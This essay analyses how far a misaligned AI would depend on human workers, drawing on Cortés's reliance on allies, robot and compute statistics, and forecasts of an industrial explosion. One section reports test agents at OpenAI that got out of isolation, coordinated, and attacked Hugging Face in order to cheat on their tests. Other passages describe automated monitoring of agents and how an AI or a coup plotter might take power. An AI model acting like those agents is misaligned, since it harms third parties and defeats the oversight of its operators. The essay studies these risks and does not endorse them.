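Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converts tokens into human work in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses the number of tokens a model needs to do the same work. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, a full day's work takes between 800,000 and 8 million tokens.

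A copy that runs around the clock at 35 tokens a second produces about 3 million tokens a day. By the second method, it does the work of 0.4 to 4 people, so the 420,000 copies would equal between 160,000 and 1.6 million workers. This estimate applies only to tasks that the model can do.

For OpenAI's actual chips in 2025, Epoch AI combined both methods and estimated about 7 million workers, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. It also divided OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain and got only about 100,000. The highest of these figures is 3,000 times the lowest. Forethought's estimate for 2030 uses the same brain comparison, so it is at least as uncertain.

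AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. The projection assumes large gains in efficiency before then. The same chips could presumably run far more copies at a slower speed.

Other people also want the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models more than triples each year, but that demand grows about tenfold. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips. It planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. A misaligned AI would run on chips owned by a company or a government, which could switch them off. The owners would be in a similar position to the Tlaxcalans in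 July 1520, who could have finished Cortés by turning him away, except that the owners might not realise they had a decision to make.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which turned out to be impossible. An agent is a copy of an AI that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. These agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

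With OpenAI's permission, two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test worked so that they could cheat on it.

The proportion that joined was higher than 700 out of 1,200 suggests. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because it might help the others, which they regarded as peers. However, most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part in the exchange of messages, perhaps because they didn't come across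 it.

The agents also organised themselves. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of them. Some agents risked failing their own tests to get information for the group. The Tlaxcalans, by contrast, asked for lordship over three cities before they renewed their alliance with Cortés. But the agents' cooperation had limits. Some acted as recruiters and pressured others to take these risks, and the group wasted effort on duplicate work and sometimes fell into conflict.

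This is the best evidence so far that large numbers of copies will work together without pay. It is weaker evidence that shared training was the reason. The agents came from more than one model, and those with impossible tasks may have cooperated because they all wanted a way to get a passing score, as people with a common interest do.

Cotra wrote afterwards that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The agents' readiness to join supports her concern, but their aims were much narrower than a takeover. In the period that investigators examined, the agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for. They also depended on OpenAI's chips throughout, and their activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of their runs ended.

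### Interpreting, intelligence and planning

Interpreting looks like the easiest job for copies of an AI to take over. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person would use in thinking about the same text. Malintzin could interpret only one conversation at a time for Cortés, while an AI could put a copy into every conversation. This would remove a bottleneck that could have stopped the Spaniards in September 1519. However, an interpreter between two hostile groups also needs both of them to trust the translation.

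Gathering intelligence is harder to hand over to copies, as the agents at OpenAI showed. Within hours, they had worked out the answers that their test asked for. But they had concluded from a published paper that the grader would also check how they got those answers, so they spent days looking for ways around a check that OpenAI wasn't running. The mistake persisted even though hundreds of agents were working on the problem. Cortés misjudged the inland armies in a similar way, but he later had Tlaxcalans to correct him. Copies with the same training and reading are likely to share blind spots, so people who know a place or an organisation from the inside would keep some of their value as informants.

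The evidence on planning is mostly about how long a task a model can handle. METR measures this by the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR put the figure for Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, at "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure. That is two working days, while Cortés's war lasted more than two years. A model that fails about half the time on tasks of that length also needs someone or something to notice the failures.

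Copies can make up for some of this by working in parallel. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem, sharing their findings as they went. They closed 97% of the performance gap they were meant to close, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

The agents worked a total of more than 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour. If the two researchers worked 40-hour weeks, the agents worked ten times as many hours as they did. An AI with many copies would have the same advantage, so the result is still relevant. But people had chosen the problem, and progress on it was easy to score, whereas nobody could have scored Cortés's decision to return to Tlaxcala until much later.

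### Administration and surveillance

Anthropic provides the best figures on administration. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the company's own ratings of how much they did:

- Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.
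- It either led or worked closely with people on more than 90%.
- It worked with full autonomy in none of the areas that the company measured.

So the agents did much of the work, but people still directed it. Most of the work was unusually well suited to copies, because software and experiments leave digital records and an agent can often test whether its code runs. But the native officials who collected tribute in Mexico had to know who had died, whose harvest had failed and who was lying about it. Agents might do this well if somebody kept good records for them, but we can't tell from Anthropic's figures whether they could do it without such records.

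Surveillance suits copies even better, because it involves so much reading. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action by the agents on this platform before they take it. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion decisions, more than even a very large police force could read, and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system looks for problems afterwards and flags around 100,000 records a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person.

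An AI could watch people in the same way when their actions left a record, though it's unclear how much it would miss. The researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had about 1,300 very long records and only six days on OpenAI's premises. They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, do most of the reading, and found these copies often unreliable. They didn't notice the model lying to them, but Mother Jones quotes them admitting that they might have missed it. A ruler who relied on copies for surveillance would have the same doubts, unless the ruler was the AI itself and had better ways to check.

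### The part of the job that is left

A model can be good at most of the tasks in a job and still be unable to do the job unaided. Epoch AI warns that its 7 million digital workers could not replace 7 million employees, because people still do many things that AI can't do, however much computing power it has. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cautions that benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, may not reflect how much real work AI has taken over. It proposes measuring the work itself, for example by the share of research spending that goes on equipment instead of staff.

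Anthropic's agents now write code faster than people can check it, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes human review as the new bottleneck. The general rule is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. Suppose copies take over 90% of a job and finish their part instantly, while people do the remaining 10% at their old pace. The job then goes ten times faster, but more copies would not speed it up further, and it doesn't get done if the people refuse to do their part.

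The few people left in such a process could therefore have far more leverage than their share of the work suggests, depending on why they are there. Some reviewers catch mistakes that would make the software fail, and an AI that wanted working software would need them or a substitute. Others are there to stop the AI from doing things the company forbids. A misaligned AI would be better off without them, so threatening to leave would give them no leverage. Anthropic's ratings don't separate the two kinds of supervision, so they are a poor measure of how much Claude depends on people.

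### A ruler who needs no followers

In their Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe people's reluctance to follow illegal or cruel orders as one of the most important checks on power in history. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were AI systems could escape this check, because their loyalty could be built in, openly or secretly. He might not need many AI soldiers, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else stepped in. After the coup, he could replace his closest supporters with AI as well.

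They don't expect AI systems to be this obedient by default. Many people would want military AI to follow the law, even if the president objected. But they worry that leaders have the authority to push for systems that obey them personally, and that a war or another emergency could rush the decision.

Forethought's argument explains how a human leader already in command could stop needing followers, but not how an AI acting for itself would come to be in command. The leader has an office, a budget and a staff who carry out his instructions, and his problem is to make the AI loyal to him. For the AI, loyalty among its copies may be the easier part, as the incident at OpenAI suggests, but it has no authority to order anyone to buy robots or hand over weapons.

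The two cases can overlap. Forethought suggests that a leader who staged a coup with AI systems that only pretended to be loyal might succeed for a time and then lose power to them. The systems would have done the work under his authority, and he would have got rid of the soldiers and officials who might have protected him.

### Who would obey an AI?

The last job on the list of what allies did for conquerors was making orders look lawful. Copies of an AI can draft many decrees, but whether anyone obeys them depends largely on who issued them. More Spaniards would not have helped Cortés give Texcoco's soldiers a lawful-looking reason to fight Tenochtitlan.

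In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups work. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting each other, so each tries to guess what the others will do. The plotters seize the radio station and announce that the army is behind them. If nobody contradicts them, the other soldiers go along and the announcement becomes true. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could be enough to carry out a coup, provided the rest don't know how many of their colleagues object.

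A general can start this process because every officer has seen people obey generals. If an AI declared itself the government, most officers would probably expect their colleagues to ignore it, and so would ignore it themselves. It might do better after winning a few fights, as Cortés did, but it would need some other source of strength to win them.

Legal standing raises a similar difficulty. An AI can't ordinarily sign a lease, hold a bank account or own a data centre in its own name, so a person or company has to do it. Foreign governments and suppliers would also have to decide whether to deal with the new ruler. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with its rule. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI might change this by replacing the people who won't cooperate. A ruler who could do that would no longer need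 legitimacy. But until machines could do those people's jobs, an AI would need their consent or at least their obedience.

In the meantime it could borrow someone else's authority, as the Spaniards did with Moctezuma and Manco Inca. An AI might act through a president, a general or a company director. Such a person could ask for a lot, because the AI can't copy the authority of his signature or his soldiers' habit of obeying him. But his leverage would last only until a rival with a similar claim offered to do the same in return for fewer concessions. After Manco rebelled, the Spaniards found other Inca nobles to work with.

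## Finding the physical work that still needs people

A president or general who lent an AI his authority could make others obey it, but somebody would still have to keep its computers running. Cortés relied on Tlaxcalan porters and carpenters for physical work. An AI would need people ranging from technicians in a data centre to miners on other continents.

The table lists the needs of one AI data centre, from the nearest to the most distant. The times are rough estimates of how soon the centre would be disrupted if one kind of work stopped and everything else continued.

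| Need | Who does the work | When the centre would suffer | What machines already do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling on site | Electricians, cooling technicians | Minutes to days after a breakdown | Routine control |
| Replacing failed parts | Data-centre technicians | Months | Finding faults and working around them |
| Network repair | Cable crews, repair ships | Hours if the last route fails | Rerouting traffic |
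| Fuel and grid | Line crews, power-station staff | Hours to weeks | Switching and balancing |
| Chip making | Engineers, equipment technicians | Years | Moving and processing wafers |
| Machine tools | Machinists, specialist fitters | Years | Much of the cutting and some assembly |
| Mining and transport | Miners, drivers, ships' crews | Weeks for fuel, years for metals | Driverless trucks and trains at some mines |

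### Power, repairs and cables

AI chips give off so much heat that a data centre can overheat within minutes of losing its cooling. If the grid fails, batteries take over until diesel generators start, which typically have fuel for a day or two. Software makes most of the moment-to-moment adjustments. Google announced in 2018 that an AI system was controlling the cooling in several of its data centres under human supervision. But when cooling equipment failed at one of its London sites in the July 2022 heatwave, Google had to switch off some of the machines while engineers repaired the equipment.

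Failed parts are a slower problem. In 2024 Meta reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3 model with 16,384 chips. Faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times, or about one fault a year for every 11 chips. Software handled nearly all the interruptions without much human help, by restarting the job from a saved point. A restart clears some faults, but software can only avoid a part that has permanently failed, so without technicians the number of working chips would gradually fall.

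At Meta's rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 25 faults a day. Suppose each needed a ten-step repair and a robot got each step right 95% of the time. It would complete only 60% of the repairs (0.95^10) and leave about ten machines a day partly repaired. If it got each step right 99.9% of the time, it would complete 99%. Real robots can often retry a step, so 60% is probably too low. But either robot could produce a video of one successful repair, so demonstrations are weak evidence of how well a robot would do sustained work.

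An engineer who worked on data-centre reliability at Google has written that it is very hard to get a robot to re-seat optical cables reliably. That is only one person's experience, but re-seating a cable is among the simpler repairs in a data centre.

An AI might not need a repair robot if its hardware can run without repairs. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of 864 servers off the Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. Nobody could replace anything inside, yet the servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of comparable ones on land. They were ordinary servers, which run cooler than AI chips, and their electricity came from the shore. Still, the experiment suggests that a repair robots can't do may not be a permanent safeguard, because designers may find a way to avoid needing it.

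Cables outside the building are harder to seal off from damage. Fishing gear and ships' anchors cause most of the 150 to 200 faults in undersea cables each year, and specialised ships haul up the broken ends so that technicians can join them. Repairing land cables requires crews who can dig. Until a cable is repaired, software reroutes its traffic, so a single break rarely matters. An AI could keep thinking inside a data centre that had lost every connection, but it could not direct anything outside it.

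### The grid, chip plants and mines

Power stations vary greatly in how long they can run without new fuel. A gas plant usually depends on a pipeline from hour to hour, a coal plant keeps weeks of fuel in its yard, and a nuclear reactor refuels every 18 to 24 months. Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, so an AI that could choose its power supply could reduce its dependence on suppliers. It would still need people or robots to repair the lines. After Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, crews took about eleven months to reconnect the last customers, with help from the mainland.

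Chip plants still need manual work, even though they look more automated than data centres. In an advanced plant, overhead tracks carry sealed boxes of silicon wafers from one machine to the next, and people seldom touch them. But TSMC employed more than 80,000 people in 2024. Many of them design processes or study data, which copies of an AI might do. Others take apart, clean and adjust the machines. The most advanced plants also depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Each has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML keeps engineers at customers' plants to maintain the machines.

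A partial test of withdrawing such engineers came in October 2022, when new American export controls led US equipment suppliers to pull their staff out of Yangtze Memory, a Chinese maker of memory chips. The company's plans suffered, but it kept producing and later expanded with more Chinese equipment. It had thousands of skilled employees of its own, and an AI without human helpers would have none. The suppliers were closer to the position of the Tlaxcalans in 1521, who were still useful but no longer the only people who could help.

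The AI would also have to make the machines without people. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build robots since the early 2000s, and it is widely reported that some of its lines can run unattended for up to 30 days. This is among the best examples of machines reproducing machines. But FANUC makes a limited range of products from parts and materials that other companies supply, and people maintain the lines between runs.

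Mining is more automated than many people would guess. At Rio Tinto's iron mines in Western Australia, driverless trucks carry the ore and driverless trains take it to port, while controllers monitor them from Perth, some 1,500 kilometres away. Mechanics still service the trucks, and the ships that collect the ore still have crews. A mine like this needs far fewer people per tonne of ore, but each remaining worker matters more, as do the last few human reviewers in an automated office.

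### What robots were doing in 2026

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, keeps the longest-running count of robots. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. IFR expects factories to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

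Most of these machines are arms that weld, lift or assemble at a fixed station, so an AI that seized control of them could not send them out to mend a power line. Factory workers also still far outnumber them. According to IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026), the world's factories have an average of 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, or one for every 66. Even South Korea, with the highest density, has about nine employees per robot. About 250,000 professional service robots also shipped in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

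Humanoid robots matter more for this question because they could in principle use the tools, ladders and doors that people use, but counts of them differ. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* gives IFR's first count, for 2025. Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real world deployment remains limited* reports that two Chinese companies, Unitree and Agibot, each made more than 5,000 that year. For 2026, 聯合新聞網's *大陸人形機器人出貨 占全球78%* (2026) gives estimates from the research firms IDC and Frost & Sullivan, and IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) gives Counterpoint's.

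| Count | Period | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | 2025 | About 7,000 |
| Unitree and Agibot only | 2025 | More than 10,000 |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Frost & Sullivan | First half of 2026 | 36,000 |
| Counterpoint | First nine months of 2026 | More than 38,000 |

Definitions explain some of the difference. IFR leaves out consumer and military models and counts only robots that operate autonomously in places designed for people. Frost & Sullivan's total for six months is nearly as high as Counterpoint's for nine, so at least one of them is probably far off. They agree that shipments are rising fast. IDC puts the increase over the first half of 2025 at 432%.

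Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoid robots sold in 2025 did no productive work. Research institutions had bought them, or companies were using them to collect data for training AI models. Carmakers, among the most eager early customers, were running trials with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

By late 2026 more of the robots had jobs, mostly dealing with the public. IT之家 reports that Counterpoint attributes most of that summer's growth to robots that guide visitors, staff reception desks or serve customers. Agibot expected to have about 1,000 in one company's theme parks by the end of the year. Another Chinese firm, Galbot, had moved its pharmacy robots from trials into daily shop operation. This is better evidence than a stage show because a shop has to open every day whether or not the robot works.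 Counterpoint still describes factory and warehouse use as proof of concept and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. Frost & Sullivan found that revenue from production work was growing faster than revenue from any other use, which is consistent with Counterpoint's account if factory revenue started very low.

Forecasts for the next few years are much higher. Bank of America expected 90,000 shipments in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, while IDC expects 750,000 in 2030. By Counterpoint's figures, manufacturers would have to ship about 52,000 in the last quarter of 2026 to reach 90,000, more than three times what they shipped in the third. Bank of America may be counting differently, but its forecast for 2026 looks too high.

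### Unfamiliar jobs and better software

Repair workers seldom meet exactly the same fault twice, so a robot's performance in unfamiliar places is more informative than its performance on tasks it has practised. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that a two-armed robot on wheels could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it made many mistakes. Newer systems presumably do better. Mistakes are also easier to fix when tidying a kitchen than when repairing a server, where forcing a connector may turn a small fault into a complete failure.

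Some people who worry about AI takeover think such limits could disappear quickly. They believe that today's robots mostly lack a good enough mind, and that a more capable AI could do skilled work with existing hardware. Having a person steer a robot can test this, because anything it still can't do is then due to its body or controls. In early 2024, researchers at Stanford University built a wheeled robot with two simple grippers for about $32,000. With a person guiding its arms, it cooked meals and did housework that few robots of the time could have managed alone.

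So better control could make existing robots considerably more useful, perhaps within months of a new model. It would not make them stronger, extend their battery life or give their grippers a sense of touch. Inside Logistics lists limited endurance among the obstacles to commercial use, alongside weak AI and a shortage of physical training data. To compete with ordinary automation, humanoids must also match its speed, energy use and maintenance costs, according to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*.

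There are also too few robots. The 38,000 humanoids that Counterpoint counted are less than half the number of people TSMC employs. If they worked day and night, each could cover about four people's weekly hours, so with the necessary skills they might be able to run one large chipmaker, but not also its suppliers, the power stations and the mines. Building many more would take supply chains that barely exist yet. Elon Musk has said that nearly all the parts of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, are new and that nobody yet supplies them in volume, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026).

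### Soldiers and armed drones

Drones now do a good deal of the fighting in some wars, but they still need people to run them. In 2011 the US Air Force needed about 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock, counting pilots, mechanics and the analysts who watched its video. The small drones that dominate the fighting in Ukraine usually need a crew of two to four to prepare, launch and steer them.

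Ukrainian units have also attacked without infantry. In December 2024 the Khartiia brigade said it had assaulted Russian positions north of Kharkiv with dozens of ground robots and flying drones. People steered these machines remotely. An AI could take over the steering, and many drones already carry software that guides them over the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link. An AI could also replace the video analysts, who were a large part of the Predator's 168. Somebody would still have to charge, arm, carry and repair the machines. An army like this would need fewer people than Cortés did, but those people, mostly mechanics and suppliers, could stop it.

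### Lee's argument from repair work

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in 2023 that an AI would depend on people because few if any robots had the dexterity to fix overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. He also doubted that an AI could secretly build the robots it lacked. Even with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, it would need permits for its factories, and the people it hired would work out what they were making, and some would tell the government. Lee concluded that we should focus on keeping AI from controlling weapons and key infrastructure, and worry less about whether anyone creates a hostile AI.

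Driving is no longer a good example from his list, since Waymo's cars carry paying passengers in several American cities without a driver. The repair jobs have held up better. But the argument holds only as long as there is at least one essential job that machines can't do, so a list from any one year can show at most that an AI would need people for now.

The point about secrecy is stronger for now, but it assumes that a robot army would look out of place. If manufacturers ship a million humanoids a year for ordinary commercial reasons, the factories will already have permits, workers and customers, so an AI would not have to hide them. It would only have to gain control of the robots afterwards. Governments would then have to watch who could give the robots orders, which is much harder than spotting a new building.

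### The RAND study

In 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively such a threat. After examining nuclear war, disease and climate change, they decided that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer lists four things an AI would need:

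- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

The team concluded that an AI would fail if it lacked any of the four abilities. It would need the last because some people would survive the initial catastrophe, and the AI would have to keep acting while power stations and networks broke down. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

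The third item matters as much as the fourth to the question of allies, because RAND's hypothetical AI needs human helpers before the catastrophe and must manage without them afterwards. Evidence from 2026 suggests it could not yet do so for long.

AI's dependence on human workers is a good reason to doubt that it could cause extinction soon, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could take over. An AI that wanted to govern would keep the power-station workers working. Dependence also restrains an AI only if the AI knows about it and wants to keep running. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist. An AI could be just as wrong about how long the grid would last without its crews.

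### Using people in place of robots

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the most direct reply to RAND, argues that an AI in control of a population could order people to do any work it had no robots for. The AI would also be in no hurry, because people who had lost control would probably not get it back. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also argues that an AI could rule without robots by enslaving people. To rule a world without people, however, it would need machines that could maintain themselves, and chip plants would be the hardest part to build. Until it had those machines, it would remain exposed to attacks on its data centres and electricity.

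This reply is right that power does not require robots. Leopold's managers in the Congo forced people to work, and Toledo's officials did the same for the mines of Potosí. But forced labour suits jobs where an overseer can check the result at the end of the day. A technician who adjusts a lithography machine slightly wrong may ruin wafers for weeks before anyone finds the cause. The AI might not be able to tell sabotage from an honest mistake, so it would have some reason to keep such people content.

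The AI would also need people to force the technicians to work. Cameras and software can identify a worker who stays at home, but without robots only another person can drag him back to the plant. The AI's human guards would have much the same leverage over it as Punjabi soldiers had over Britain in 1857. They could ask for more than the technicians they guarded, at least until the AI had machines to replace them.

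## Estimating how long an AI would depend on people

An AI's human guards and technicians would keep their leverage until it had enough machines to replace them. How long that took would depend on how soon robots could do the full range of physical work, including making more robots, and how fast their numbers grew after that. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate the speed of that growth in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

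### Three stages of an industrial explosion

They define an industrial explosion as a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to start later than the rapid improvement of AI itself and to go more slowly. They estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every year or less, while robots take perhaps one to four years. Copies of a model can also start running immediately, but manufacturing a million humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

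In the first stage, people still do the physical work and AI tells them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that the AI could watch them and give advice as they went along. Forethought multiplies three guesses:

- Individual workers become about twice as productive.
- Better-run firms become about three times as productive.
- The number of manual workers doubles, as people whose thinking work is no longer useful change jobs.

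These factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10 times today's physical output. The last guess looks high for the world as a whole, because many people already do physical work. Without it, the gain would be about sixfold. Part of the best firms' advantage also comes from better equipment, which other firms wouldn't get from advice.

In this stage an AI would need human labour more than ever, but it might depend less on any particular worker. If a novice following instructions through an earpiece can do most of an electrician's job, the electrician is much easier to replace, even though a person still has to do the manual work.

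The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories. A large set of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they could reproduce the whole set, though no single robot would copy itself. Forethought expects robots to replace people gradually, as the robots become better at one task after another.

The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things at the atomic scale. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies in ideal conditions can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought thinks robot doublings might eventually take days or weeks. This stage is the most speculative part of the model and matters least here, because in the model an AI would already have stopped needing people in the second stage.

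### Two routes to a one-year doubling

The robot doubling time is how long the world's stock of robots takes to double. Forethought estimates that the latest doubling took six years. With today's physical technology but plenty of AI to run the machines, it estimates that a doubling might take about a year.

The first route to this figure compares what factories are worth with what they produce:

**doubling time = value of the capital ÷ value it adds in a year**

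In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, manufacturing would take about 2.1 years to produce as much capital as it already has.

The note prints both amounts in billions of dollars, but they should be in trillions. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026) gives manufacturing output for 2022 as $2.281 trillion in 2017 prices. Opportimes (2026), a news site that cites the Commerce Department, gives $2.65 trillion, which matches Forethought's figure. For capital, the Bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) puts all private business buildings, equipment and other fixed assets at $33.7 trillion at the end of 2022. A manufacturing share of $5.4 trillion, or 16%, is plausible. The misprint doesn't affect the result, because the doubling time is a ratio. The note's summary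 table also inverts both formulas, but the calculations use them correctly.

Forethought then lowers its estimate from two years to one. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, though robot factories could make up for this by running day and night. But very capable AI managers might cut the time by a factor of two to four, and almost all of the reduction depends on that guess. The method also assumes that plants which now make cars, food and medicines could switch to making factories and be just as productive. Mines and power stations would have to grow too, and they generally need more capital for each dollar of output.

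The second route is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the usual productivity would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought considers this too simple. The $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory, whose cost is normally spread over perhaps ten years. If robots had to build a new factory for every doubling, the factory cost per robot would be ten times as high with a doubling every year, and five times as high with one every two years. In two years a robot would earn $480,000, which nearly covers a fivefold increase even if the entire $100,000 was factory cost. So Forethought lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, then halves it to about a year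 or less, because AI would replace the human designers and managers whose pay might be half the cost of a robot. Forethought is right to put less weight on this route, since this method uses today's wages to value every robot's work, however many robots there are.

Both methods give about a year, but the appendix concludes that the first robot doublings would probably take "a few years", noting that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high. One year is therefore the fast end of Forethought's range.

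Growth was slower still in the best real example, China, where the number of industrial robots doubled within three years, from 1 million in 2021 to 2 million in 2024 (China Daily, 2025). China had the strongest demand, and people did much of the work. The world's stock grew by 9% in 2025 (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) and would take eight years to double at that rate.

### From 5 million robots to a billion

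An example shows how much the doubling time matters. It makes four assumptions:

- The world starts with 5 million robots, the number of industrial robots in 2025.
- An AI needs 1 billion to do without people, about one for every eight people alive.
- No robots wear out.
- Supplies of energy and materials keep up.

The number then has to grow 200-fold, which is 7.6 doublings. That takes about 46 years if the number doubles every six years, or 7.6 years if it doubles every year.

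The pace might also increase, because products usually become cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Forethought collects estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve, and its figure for the whole economy is three. If robots follow that pattern, their growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the rest take about five months, for a total of 4.9 years.

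Nobody has reliable data of this kind for robots. Forethought found one estimate, a single doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish the underlying numbers. Forethought thinks the growth rate would double after between one and five doublings of the stock. If the first doubling takes one year, the total time ranges from 2.0 to 6.3 years.

These times also leave out physical limits. A solar-powered robot factory, for instance, could not copy itself until its panels had collected enough energy to make the next factory's panels, which takes very roughly a year with current technology. Doublings of three months, like the last ones in the accelerating example, would need better panels or another source of energy.

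### Why factory arms are a poor starting point

Nearly all of the 5 million robots in the example are the wrong kind for jobs like repairing power lines. Under the standard definition, an industrial robot is a programmable manipulator that can move along at least three axes, but it doesn't have to be able to travel. Most are fixed arms, so having more of them wouldn't get the lines repaired.

Humanoid robots are a better starting point. By the counts given earlier, manufacturers shipped roughly 50,000 of them from January 2025 through September 2026, though few could do skilled work. Growing from 50,000 to a billion takes 14.3 doublings.

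| Time for each doubling | From 5 million robots | From 50,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | 46 years | 86 years |
| Three years | 23 years | 43 years |
| One year | 7.6 years | 14.3 years |
| Three years at first, with the pace doubling after every three doublings | 15 years | 17 years |
| One year at first, with the pace doubling after every three doublings | 4.9 years | 5.8 years |

The smaller start nearly doubles the wait if growth stays steady, but adds only a year or two if growth accelerates, because most of the extra doublings happen when the pace is already very fast. The first doublings from a small base might also be easier than the table assumes. Forethought expects existing factories to switch to making robots, and car plants could presumably supply a few million before anyone had to build new factories. The arms would help make those robots.

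None of these times starts today, because the model begins when robots can do all the necessary work, and they can't yet. In May 2026, the International Federation of Robotics said it didn't expect mass adoption of humanoids as universal factory helpers in the near or medium term. The federation represents an industry that mostly sells robot arms, so it may underrate a competing product, but its view fits the small number of humanoids doing production work in 2026.

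### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, proposed a test for when AI would no longer need people. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. That would require chips, power stations, mines and robots, and software good enough to run them. She thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

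In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI could become self-sufficient. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main evidence is how slowly working robots have spread. He first saw Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunches along pavements, six years before the debate. They worked well and needed no obvious breakthrough, so he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human help and thin profits held them back. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

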